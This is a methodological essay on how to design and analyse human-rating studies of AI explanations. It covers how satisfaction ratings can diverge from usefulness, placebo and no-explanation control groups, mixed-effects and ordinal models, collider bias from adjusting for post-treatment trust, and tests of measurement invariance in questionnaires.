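false trust = wrong accepted / (right accepted + wrong accepted)

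If right and wrong answers are equally common, wrong answers make up 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3% of the answers people accepted when they saw the answer alone, and 58.0 / (74.0 + 58.0) = 43.9% when they also saw a justification. The share fell because justifications raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. The abstract's claim that traces and justifications raised acceptance whether or not the answer was correct is also too strong, because traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged.

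The more worrying result concerns what people did when they liked an explanation.

| | Rated helpful: accepted | Rated helpful: judged correctly | Rated unhelpful: accepted | Rated unhelpful: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 86.7% | 55.8% | 35.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 77.3% | 57.0% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Justification | 69.3% | 59.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 59.7% | 64.0% | 50.9% | 50.9% |

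When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but judged it correctly less often than when they found the trace unhelpful. Pafla and colleagues also found that higher satisfaction went with worse performance. The trace ratings were still somewhat informative. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with about 44% of those with unhelpful ones, but people acted as if the difference were far larger.

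Participants rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was correct, so their decision may have partly influenced the rating. Someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it. When explanations gave arguments for and against the answer, helpful ratings were associated with better judgement (64.0% compared with 50.9%). This makes sense if people call a one-sided argument helpful when it convinces them, and a two-sided one helpful when it shows them which side is stronger.

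Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
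| Justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation, and arguments on both sides may have led some of them to abandon a correct view. People who were unsure did best with arguments on both sides. For people who couldn't solve the problem at all, justifications were the least useful kind of explanation, and 53.6% of the answers they accepted with a justification were wrong. The first column is based on few answers, possibly only 13 in some groups, so its differences may be due to chance.

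Earlier evidence on two-sided explanations is less encouraging. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared several kinds of help with checking facts. People were less confident with two-sided explanations than with retrieved evidence, whether their judgements were right or wrong, so their lower confidence didn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

### Doesn't satisfaction matter anyway?

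*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* argues that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Most of the experiments above showed the explanation directly to paid participants, whereas a customer can ignore it. If a share *u* of people use an explanation and it improves their decisions by *b* percentage points, the average benefit is *u* × *b*. If 30% of people use a disliked explanation that helps by 10 points, the average benefit is 3 points. If 80% use a popular one that helps by 5 points, the average benefit is 4 points.

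The argument works only if *b* is greater than zero. An app with placebic explanations may delight its users without helping them, and its satisfaction scores won't show this. If an explanation makes decisions worse, its popularity increases the total harm. Some companies may care about satisfaction for its own sake, perhaps because customers want to feel that someone has given them a proper answer. Ratings are the right measure for that goal, which is different from helping users make better decisions.

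Automatic scores don't solve the problem. The same paper examined scores that compare a system's explanation with the sentences people had marked as the right evidence. Most of the correlations between these scores and human ratings were below 0.5. For the main score on a public leaderboard, the correlations fell among more recent systems, and some became negative. The paper attributes this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people start aiming for it. Weak correlations don't show whether the scores or the ratings better indicate usefulness, since neither measures what people can do with the explanation.

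### When ratings and usefulness can agree

Ratings should be a better guide when raters can see an explanation's main flaw. People will give an unreadable saliency map a low score for clarity and also learn nothing from it. The same goes for a justification that contradicts itself. But raters can't see that a fluent justification is missing the one fact that would have exposed the error.

It also helps if raters can check the answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people rated right and wrong answers differently only when they had sources. Even then, ratings don't measure how much an explanation helps, since raters may mark down an explanation that shows the answer is wrong.

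Studies should ask raters about the kind of help that matters, and raters need some experience of it. People who have just taken a test know more about whether an explanation prepared them for it than people who have only read the explanation. But if test-takers have also seen their marks, their ratings may add little information beyond the marks.

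## How can a study's design keep these influences apart?

Researchers can separate most of these influences, but they need several techniques, and each has a drawback. Random assignment deals with differences between raters, but it doesn't stop people from liking an explanation because it fits what they already believe. To address that, researchers also have to control which outputs people see and what they know beforehand, and choose which control groups to include.

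### What random assignment does

In random assignment, chance decides which explanation method each participant sees. Expertise, strictness and initial trust are then the same in every group on average, even if nobody measured them, so they can't act as confounders. Small groups can still differ by luck. If 30% of people know the subject well, the share of such people will typically differ by about 13 percentage points between two random groups of 25, and by about 4 between two groups of 250.

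Even with random assignment, raters can score a plausible but unfaithful explanation method above a faithful one. Suppose method A always attributes the fake-review detector's decisions to gushing praise, which the detector didn't rely on, while method B correctly highlights the word "daughter". Half of all raters think fake reviews gush, and they give an extra point to any explanation that matches this belief. Random assignment puts equal shares of these raters in both groups, but only A's explanations get the extra point, so A's average rating rises by half a point.

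The method causes the higher ratings here, so agreement with belief is a mediator, not a confounder. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a sound causal effect on a badly chosen measure is "a credible answer to the wrong question".

### Taking prior belief away

A study can invent a subject that nobody has beliefs about. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people apply rules about which meals or medicines suited various aliens. Each question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't carry over what they had learned. An on-screen dictionary showed everyone what belonged to each category, such as which foods counted as grains. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) used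 artificial data with inputs called *a*, *b* and so on.

Invented topics remove almost all of the influence of prior belief (*B*), but ratings can still depend on things other than the explanation. Lage's participants rated how hard each explanation was to use from 1 to 5. Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten raised the difficulty rating by about 0.4 points. Asking participants whether a changed input would alter the answer, instead of asking for the system's recommendation, raised it by a whole point.

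Using aliens also had drawbacks. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only 367 in the analysis, mostly because the rest failed the practice questions. Those who remained may be better at logic than typical users. The researchers also wrote the rules by hand, and the rules fully determined the right answer, so none of the explanations could be unfaithful. A study with an invented subject can test which format is easier to follow, but not whether people would believe a plausible but false explanation, because they don't know what is plausible for an alien.

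A real but unfamiliar subject is less artificial. Shymanski and colleagues chose Social Security partly because few people know the best age to claim it. Their previous experiment used chess puzzles, where participants' prior knowledge varied more. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a protocol for testing explanations of image classifiers, used bird species and hid their names. But people who don't know a subject miss mistakes that real users might notice.

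Researchers can also keep a familiar subject but make participants' own beliefs a poor predictor of the model's answers. González and colleagues did this by adding a poor model, and their ranking of two highlighting methods reversed. They argue that practice alone won't remove belief bias, because people fall back on their own answers when the model is usually right. This design requires at least one extra set of participants.

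### Showing everyone the same outputs

If two explanation methods come with different outputs, perceived accuracy (*A*) differs too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight features of each flat, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature versions to predict the same rounded price for all but one of the flats.

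Everyone saw the same flats, so differences between these groups had to come from chance or from how the researchers presented the model. The study measured people's estimates, but the same design would work for ratings.

Results from a fixed set of items may not apply to other items. Palod and colleagues compromised by giving everyone the same four exam problems and drawing another four at random for each person.

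Researchers can also balance right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, so that people can't rely on their own answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did this for photographs of huskies and wolves, which most people can already tell apart. Slack and colleagues instead balanced the number of "yes" and "no" answers, so that someone who always gave the same answer would score only 50%.

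Researchers also have to choose the order of the items. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put two flats with odd layouts last, so that the model's obvious mistakes on them couldn't lower participants' trust during the first ten. This protected the earlier answers, but it made the effect of an odd layout hard to separate from the effect of coming last. People who overlooked the mistakes might just have been tired.

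The usual alternative is *counterbalancing*, which varies the order between people so that each item appears early and late equally often. This stops order from favouring particular items on average. First impressions still add noise to individual ratings, because each person sees the items in some order.

### Recording beliefs and trust first

If participants give their own answer before they see the AI's, researchers can tell whether a low rating followed a wrong output or one the rater disagreed with. But participants' answers may not be independent if they have already seen the AI's answers to earlier questions. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the price of each flat, then showed them the model's price before moving on to the next. People who could see the model's two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's prices, even before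 seeing those prices, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier flats. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected all 12 estimates before they mentioned the model.

Committing to an answer first can also change how people respond to the AI. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model's inflated price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. This difference disappeared when people made their own estimates first. The researchers suggest making an estimate helped people notice the strange layout. Asking for the rater's own answer may therefore remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

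In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, participants gave separate estimates of the true value and of what the AI would predict. This would help with the ambiguity in the job-applicant study by Hunsicker and colleagues, where "a value that I expected" could have meant either.

Researchers should also measure trust before people see any explanations. Asking about trust can itself affect behaviour, as an early question about accuracy did in the lie-detection study by Bhattacharya and colleagues. Researchers can measure this effect by asking only a random half of participants.

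Feedback on performance can change ratings too. Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people three times to rate how well they understood the explanation method. The average rating was 3.7 before the task, 3.8 after it and 3.5 once people had seen their own scores. Lage and colleagues avoided this by collecting each rating before telling participants whether their answer was correct.

Researchers can make participants' expectations more alike by telling everyone the same accuracy figure, but it is hard to choose one when half the outputs are wrong. Saying the model is 95% accurate would mislead people, and saying 50% would make them suspicious of everything.

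Practice trials are often a better way to give everyone the same expectations. Before the main task, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model's predicted price and the real price for ten flats, so everyone started with the same evidence of the model's accuracy. Practice also gives people time to learn an unfamiliar format, but their ratings then no longer reflect what a first-time user would think.

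### Control groups

A no-explanation group shows what people do when they see only the AI's output. Such a group is essential for measuring decisions but not much use for studying ratings, because its members have no explanation to rate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) had to leave out its no-explanation cases when it analysed how clear people found the explanations.

Studies should compare ratings of real explanations with ratings of placebic ones that match them in length, format and polish. Many use a much weaker comparison. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that had tested their claims on people, and many of these only asked whether something was explainable or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

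Any explanation might help by making people pay more attention, so Colin and colleagues included one control group that saw no explanations and another that saw a placebo. The placebo was a map of the parts of a photograph that naturally catch the eye, regardless of what the model had used. The researchers divided each group's accuracy at predicting the model by the accuracy of the group that saw no explanations. The placebo scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on three tasks, while the best real method reached 1.34 on the task with huskies and wolves. Having a map to look at therefore didn't help much by itself. The placebo's scores are too close to 1 to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

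The HIVE study's results are harder to interpret because it lacked these groups. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With GradCAM heatmaps, they accepted 72% of the right bird predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The study had no group without explanations, since people who saw neither species names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging. But some people may tend to say yes regardless, and a group with random heatmaps could have shown how many.

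Their other task avoids this problem. Participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own heatmap, and picked the correct one, so they couldn't accept everything. They chose correctly 71% of the time when the model was right but only 26% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

An online participant in the control group, which gets no explanation, can now ask a chatbot for one, which makes the groups more alike than the researchers intended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this problem contamination.

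### One method per person, or several?

In a *between-subjects* study, each person sees only one explanation method, so what they learn from one method can't affect their view of another. Colin and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid the practice effects possible in Hase and Bansal's study.

The drawback of having each person rate only one method is that differences in how strictly people rate no longer cancel out, so the study needs more participants. If people's ratings of two methods correlate at 0.6, a study in which everyone rates both needs only about a fifth as many participants for the same precision.

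*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* used a within-subjects design to compare several versions of Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the input features. It randomised and blinded the conditions and kept the screen layout the same. A within-subjects design makes sense when the participants are experts and hard to recruit.

In either design, it helps to ask about the answer and the explanation separately. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct, how confident participants were, how much they trusted it and whether the explanation had helped. People who object to the answer can then say so without marking down the explanation, although a halo effect may still link their replies. Adding questions doesn't always help, however. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to score several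 vague qualities on fine scales, because people can differ greatly in how they score them.

### A design with 24 items

Suppose researchers want to compare two kinds of saliency map, A and B, for the fake-review detector. They randomly assign each participant to A, B or a placebo that tints the same number of words at random. Everyone sees the same 24 reviews with the same verdicts, six for each cell of this table. (Genuine reviews can fill the cells in the same way.)

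| | Most people would agree | Most people would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | Obvious fake, marked "fake" | Convincing fake, marked "fake" |
| Verdict wrong | Convincing fake, marked "genuine" | Obvious fake, marked "genuine" |

The researchers first ask other people to label the reviews without the detector, then use those labels to sort them. They could instead use each participant's own opinion, but if they ask for it after showing the map, the map may already have changed it.

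The reviews come in six blocks of four, each containing one review from every cell, and the researchers rotate which block comes first. Everyone has therefore seen six right verdicts and six wrong ones by the halfway point. For each review, participants say whether the verdict is correct and then rate from 1 to 7 how well the map shows the detector's reasons. They also report their trust in the detector before the first review, after the twelfth and after the last. The researchers use an erasure test to check the map's faithfulness separately.

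The average ratings might look like this:

| | Right, agree | Right, disagree | Wrong, agree | Wrong, disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Map B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Placebo | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- **Real maps and placebo.** Both maps beat the placebo by a point, so people were responding to more than the presence of coloured words.
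- **Agree and disagree.** The placebo loses a point when people are likely to disagree with the verdict. Its random words don't reflect anyone's reasons, so this is probably a reaction to the verdict itself. Map A loses two points, and the extra point probably depends on whether its words match the rater's own reasons. Map B loses only 0.4.
- **Right and wrong.** With likely agreement held constant, correctness makes no difference to ratings of A. Ratings of B are 0.5 points higher when the verdict is right, so B may be showing people something that helps them recognise mistakes.
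- **Trust over time.** The first trust score shows whether the groups started out alike. If trust later rises more with A than with the placebo, the maps are the likely cause, because the verdicts were identical.

A study with a typical mix of outputs would have missed most of this. If the detector were right 90% of the time, and people agreed with 90% of its right verdicts and half of its wrong ones, map A would average 5.22 and map B 4.88, and the researchers would probably choose A.

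The faithfulness test determines whether that would be a mistake. If A fails, much of its lead comes from matching what people already believed, but if it passes, people may like it because the detector's reasoning really is similar to theirs.

One weakness of this design is that convincing fakes may be longer or better written than obvious ones, which could affect ratings of the maps. A second detector that gives the opposite verdicts, like the label-swapped classifier in the tweet study by Papenmeier and colleagues, would let researchers put the same review in both columns. Six reviews per cell is also a small sample, however many people rate them. Because every block contains the same mix of right and wrong verdicts, testing the effect of early errors would require another group that sees the wrong verdicts first.

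Extra groups needn't cost much. Kim, Meister and colleagues paid $70 for one study with 50 participants. They say the main obstacles are the time and skill needed to design a study and build its interface. Free tools such as HIVE and *WebXAII* (2025) can reduce both.

### The loss of realism

A participant who sees a mistake in every second output will probably trust the system less than a real customer would, and read its explanations more suspiciously. Researchers accept this because mistakes are otherwise too rare to study. With a 95% accurate detector, a participant would need to read about 240 reviews to see the 12 mistakes in the design above. One compromise is to show each participant two mistakes among 24 reviews, and vary which two between participants. The study would then need six times as many participants to collect the same number of ratings of wrong outputs.

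Slack and colleagues call their own experiments "necessarily artificial and limited in scope". They argue that if people can't follow a model even in such a simple setting, nobody should call it interpretable. This is reasonable, but people's ability to follow rules about aliens is little evidence of how they would judge an explanation of their own refused loan.

Simplifying an explanation to make a test fair can also change what the test measures. One model in the HIVE study reaches its answer through a decision tree with up to ten steps. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to make only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object that complexity is part of an explanation, and that hiding it makes comparisons unfair. Their objection is reasonable, because the pilot participants' reaction was evidence about how usable the full explanation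 was.

Sperrle and colleagues want studies to simulate real use more closely instead of measuring variables in isolation, particularly where the stakes are high. But a realistic study alone would show that map A scores higher, but not why. It would be better to run the controlled study first, then a smaller one with real users and the detector's normal accuracy. Results from the first study predict the ratings in the second, such as 5.22 for A and 4.88 for B. If the ratings in the second study are very different from those predictions, the artificial setting probably changed how people rate, or real users differ from the people in the first study.

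## How can the analysis correct for what the design leaves?

A statistical model can adjust ratings for strict raters, difficult items, wrong answers and the trust people started with, if the researchers recorded the relevant information. It can't remove the advantage of a method whose reasons people already believe, because that advantage comes with the method. Adjusting for the wrong variable can make the results worse. In an example below, an explanation that raises ratings seems to lower them once the researcher adjusts for trust.

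### A model of one rating

Researchers usually analyse repeated ratings with a *mixed-effects model*, a kind of regression that allows for several ratings coming from the same person. In the study of saliency maps A and B from the previous section, the score that rater *i* gives to the map for review *j* could be:

*R*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁*M*ᵢ + β₂*C*ⱼ + β₃*G*ᵢⱼ + β₄*T*ᵢ + β₅*N*ᵢⱼ + β₆*M*ᵢ*C*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

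| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* | explanation method (0 for map A, 1 for map B) |
| *C* | answer correctness (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong) |
| *G* | agreement (1 if the verdict matches the rater's own answer) |
| *T* | the rater's trust before the first explanation |
| *N* | trial number (1 for the first review, 24 for the last) |
| *MC* | interaction between method and correctness |
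| *u* | random effect for the rater |
| *v* | random effect for the review |
| *ε* | everything else |

Each β is the change in the rating when its variable goes up by one and the others stay the same. In the earlier example, where one method was paired with a more accurate model, the correctness term would remove the false 0.45-point lead. This works only if each method has both right and wrong answers. If A's answers were all right and B's all wrong, no analysis could separate the effect of the method from the effect of correctness.

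The agreement term covers only the verdict, so a method that highlights popular reasons keeps its advantage in β₁.

Researchers can sometimes also add a term for raters' beliefs about the model's reasons. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences with randomly coloured words. People rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged whether the text was positive or negative. The analysis included each word's own sentiment. When words were coloured equally deeply, people rated strongly positive or negative ones as more important, presumably because those words would have mattered to them.

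Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences, perhaps because people held back their highest scores at first. In a German version with 25 people, the rise levelled off about halfway through, so a linear term for trial number would not have fitted both experiments. People in these experiments rated a word's importance, and ratings of explanation quality might drift differently.

### Why repeated ratings are not independent

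If 100 people each rate 24 reviews, the study has 2,400 ratings but far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. When differences between raters account for a share ρ of the variation, *m* ratings from one person tell us as much about a group's average as this many ratings from different people:

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, 24 ratings from one person carry about as much information as 2.4 ratings from different people, and the 2,400 ratings carry about as much as 235. An ordinary regression treats all the ratings as independent, so its margin of error for a comparison between two groups of raters would be about a third as wide as it should be.

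The random effect for the rater accounts for how generous each person is, and the one for the review accounts for whatever makes everyone rate its maps higher or lower. The model estimates how much these effects vary and assumes that they are unrelated to the method. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable for raters. If generous people had chosen map A themselves, the random effect would not correct the resulting bias.

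This model still assumes that B's advantage over A is the same for every review. Researchers can drop that assumption by adding a *random slope*, which lets the advantage vary between reviews. Without it, the margin of error applies to the reviews in the study and is of little use for new ones. Similarly, Truss and colleagues gave each of their seven scenarios a fixed term. That is sensible with so few scenarios, but it doesn't show how much the benefit of added text would vary across other charts.

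Results can depend more on the items than on the participants. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people each judged 16 listings with AI advice. Their accuracy depended heavily on the listing, while the estimated variation between participants was almost zero.

### A published example

The rater study in *QED* fitted this kind of model to 14,115 judgements by 354 people on 100 questions. The outcome was whether a person correctly judged an AI's answer to be right or wrong, so the results concern people's accuracy, not their ratings of explanations. Everyone saw the answer highlighted in a passage. One group also saw the relevant sentence highlighted, and another saw a full explanation, which marked phrases in the question and passage that referred to the same thing.

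| Highlighting | Judged correctly, AI wrong | Judged correctly, AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | about 45% | 90.4% |
| Answer and sentence | 47.1% | 92.4% |
| Full explanation | 49.7% | 90.6% |

The model had terms for the answer's correctness, the type of highlighting and their interaction, plus random effects for raters and questions. Because the outcome was yes or no, it predicted the logarithm of the odds of a correct judgement (the log-odds). When the AI was wrong, the full explanation raised the log-odds by 0.25. For a typical rater and question, the probability of a correct judgement rose from 42.3% to 48.5%.

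Whether a rater spotted the mistake depended much more on the question than on the explanation. The random effects had standard deviations of 0.63 for raters and 0.90 for questions. Without an explanation, a typical rater would therefore spot the mistake 64% of the time on a question one standard deviation easier than average, and 23% of the time on a question one standard deviation harder.

### Why the interaction is often the main result

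In the previous section's example, ratings of map B were 0.5 points higher when the verdict was right, while correctness made no difference to ratings of map A. That 0.5-point difference is the interaction β₆. If the aim is to help people notice mistakes, β₆ is more useful than the overall average rating, which was the same for both maps.

In a model with an interaction, β₁ is the difference between the methods when *C* is zero, so here it applies only to wrong verdicts. Its value is −0.25 because B averages 4.25 on those verdicts and A averages 4.5. This doesn't mean that B is worse overall, since the difference for right verdicts is β₁ + β₆ = +0.25.

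*QED* probably contains a similar misreading. It reports that full explanations significantly lowered accuracy on right answers, but its table gives 90.4% without them and 90.6% with them. The published coefficients for right answers are 2.94 with only the answer highlighted and 2.69 with the full explanation. The difference of −0.25 is most likely the interaction, which has to be added to the 0.25 gain on wrong answers to get the effect on right ones. That effect is zero, so the explanations helped people catch mistakes and made no difference when the AI was right.

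Analyzing only wrong answers can also mislead. Palod and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models to their exam-problem study and report them in an appendix. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided justification as with arguments for and against (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). But justifications also raised acceptance of right answers. Based on the published acceptance rates, they multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.56 for wrong answers and 1.36 for right ones. The interaction is the ratio of these two figures, only about 1.15, so justifications seem mostly to have made people more willing to accept any answer.

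The same models strengthen the evidence about ratings. The odds of people rating a reasoning trace as helpful were 0.41 times the odds of them rating arguments on both sides as helpful (*p* < .001).

### When ratings need an ordinal model

The model above treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. An *ordinal model* assumes only that the scores are in order. It places each opinion on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the thresholds at which people move from one score to the next.

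This matters most when many ratings are near the top or bottom. Suppose people's opinions of B are one unit higher than their opinions of A, whether the verdict is right or wrong. Opinions vary with a standard deviation of 1, and people round them to the nearest whole number from 1 to 7.

| | Average opinion of A | Average opinion of B | Average rating of A | Average rating of B | Gap in ratings |
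|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 6 | 7 | 5.93 | 6.62 | 0.69 |
| Verdict wrong | 4 | 5 | 4.00 | 4.99 | 0.99 |

B's advantage seems bigger when the verdict is wrong only because nobody can give more than 7. An ordinal model can avoid mistaking this limit of the scale for a real interaction. Schuff and colleagues used one for their importance ratings, and *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) used ordinal mixed models for ratings of comprehension, mental effort and naturalness. A standard model is usually adequate for the average of several items when most scores are in the middle of the scale.

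### Standardising scores within raters

Another way to deal with generous raters is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide the results by that rater's standard deviation. This *standardising* puts everyone on the same scale, but it discards differences in raters' averages and spreads, which may matter.

Say one person rates four maps 5, 5, 5 and 6, and another rates them 1, 1, 1 and 7. The first person's ratings have an average of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second person's have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3. After standardising, both sets of scores become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. This removes the difference between someone who thought all four maps were fairly good and someone who thought three were terrible. Researchers also have to leave out anyone who gave every map the same score, because their standard deviation is zero.

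If each person sees only one method, standardising each person's ratings removes the difference between the methods. Everyone's average becomes zero, so both methods' averages do too. A random effect for the rater accounts for how generous each person is without removing that difference. Standardising is more defensible when everyone rates both methods and the researchers only want to know which one people prefer.

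### Which trust score to adjust for

Adjusting for trust measured before the first explanation removes some noise and corrects for chance differences between the groups. Trust measured afterwards is different, because the explanation may have changed it.

Suppose researchers randomly give people either a detailed explanation (*E* = 1) or a brief one (*E* = 0). People also differ in some disposition *U* that nobody measured, such as a general fondness for technology. Trust after the explanation is *T* = *E* + *U*, and the rating, measured from an arbitrary zero, is:

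*R* = 0.2*E* + 0.5*T* + 0.6*U*

To find the *total effect* of the detailed explanation, replace *T* with *E* + *U*:

*R* = 0.2*E* + 0.5(*E* + *U*) + 0.6*U* = 0.7*E* + 1.1*U*

Random assignment makes *U* the same on average in both groups, so the average ratings differ by 0.7. Of this, 0.5 comes through trust. The remaining 0.2 is the *direct effect*, the amount the detailed explanation would add to the rating if an intervention held trust fixed without changing *U*.

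A researcher who wants the direct effect might run a regression of the rating on *E* and *T*. The regression can't include *U*, but *T* = *E* + *U* means that *U* = *T* − *E*. Substituting this gives:

*R* = 0.2*E* + 0.5*T* + 0.6(*T* − *E*) = −0.4*E* + 1.1*T*

The coefficient for the detailed explanation is −0.4, although its total and direct effects are both positive. Comparing two people who have the same level of trust helps show why.

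| | *E* | *U* | *T* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the brief explanation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Saw the detailed explanation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

The person who saw the brief explanation reached the same level of trust without the help of a longer one, so they must like technology more, which also raises their rating. Comparing people with equal trust therefore means comparing people who differ in how much they like technology.

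Trust is a *collider* here, meaning that both *E* and *U* affect it. *Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that adjusting for a collider creates an association where there was none. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this happens even when researchers randomise the treatment. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression Coefficients* (2025) distinguishes two problems with adjusting for a mediator. The adjustment can remove the part of the effect that goes through the mediator, which lowers 0.7 to 0.2, and can add collider bias, which lowers 0.2 to −0.4.

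Real trust scores also contain variation unrelated to *U*, which makes the bias smaller. If *U* accounts for a share *s* of the variation in trust among people who saw the same explanation, the coefficient is 0.2 − 0.6*s*. It is negative whenever *s* is more than a third, and is −0.1 when *s* is a half.

If the researchers had measured trust before the explanation, and that score reflected *U* perfectly, adjusting for it would have given the correct total effect of 0.7 with less noise. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) generally advises against adjusting for variables measured after a treatment, though it notes that some of them do no harm. Adjusting for a later trust score would be safe if the explanation didn't change anyone's trust, but researchers can rarely assume that.

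The same caution applies to agreement in the rating model if people give their own answer only after reading the explanation.

Mediation analysis needs a mediator measured after exposure, so it must assume that no variable like *U* distorts the result. Truss and colleagues estimated that 0.24 of the 0.26-point increase in trust came through better self-rated understanding. They compared each person's ratings with and without the added text, which removes the effect of stable dispositions. But someone who liked the text could have rated both understanding and trust higher for that reason, and this would be counted as trust gained through understanding. The surprise study by Hunsicker and colleagues has a similar weakness.

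### Do experts and novices use the scale alike?

None of these adjustments helps if the questions mean different things to different groups. *Measurement invariance* means that people who feel the same way answer in the same way, whichever group they belong to. To test it, researchers model the answer to each item:

answer = *a* + *b* × satisfaction + error

Here *b* is how strongly the item reflects satisfaction, and *a* is where answers start. The test has three main steps:

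1. *Configural* invariance: the same items belong together in both groups.
2. *Metric* invariance: each item also has the same *b* in both groups.
3. *Scalar* invariance: each item also has the same *a*.

Researchers need the third step before they can compare averages. Suppose experts and novices are equally satisfied with an explanation, but experts have a higher standard for agreeing that it is complete and sufficiently detailed. If experts therefore rate both items one point lower, their average on the eight-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale falls by 0.25 points. In the no-code study by Abarca and colleagues, experts were more critical of these two qualities. They may have been less satisfied or had a stricter idea of what "complete" means.

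At each step, researchers check how much worse the model fits when they force more of it to be equal across groups. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) used common limits: CFI, a measure of fit, could fall by no more than 0.01, and RMSEA, a measure of misfit, could rise by no more than 0.015. Its reliance scale passed all three steps when students were compared by gender, by whether they were the first in their family at university, and by whether they studied science or another subject.

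The trust scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) does less well. It worked alike for men and women, but on some items, people with the same level of trust scored differently depending on their country. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* comes closest to comparing novices with experts. Among 576 people, it found invariance between frequent and infrequent users of language models. But that scale measures acceptance and fear, and frequent users aren't necessarily experts, so the result is weak evidence that novices' and experts' ratings of explanations are comparable.

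### What tests of the scales found

A high Cronbach's alpha shows that people answer a scale's items consistently, but not that the scale measures what it is meant to measure. Hoffman and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite high alphas as results of validity tests for trust scales.

Scharowski and Brühlmann split the most common trust questionnaire into scales for trust and distrust. This lowered the RMSEA, a measure of misfit, from 0.157 to 0.103, but they wanted less than 0.06. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, so they overlapped a lot but weren't exact opposites. They recommend reporting the scores separately, though they acknowledge that people may simply respond differently to negatively worded items. Yamani, Long and colleagues also found two constructs in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024).

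Newer scales are designed to measure narrower things. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) measures whether people understand a model's input features, which would help explain why someone finds a list of important features unclear. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, ask separately how much transparency users want and how much they feel they have. They criticise the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for asking whether an explanation is complete, since users don't always want completeness.

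*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents six items about how well people feel they can predict a system. In the first test, 200 people each saw one of five versions of an invented classifier that sorted coloured shapes. The items had an alpha of 0.96, and scores differed clearly between the versions overall, although only six of the ten pairwise differences were significant.

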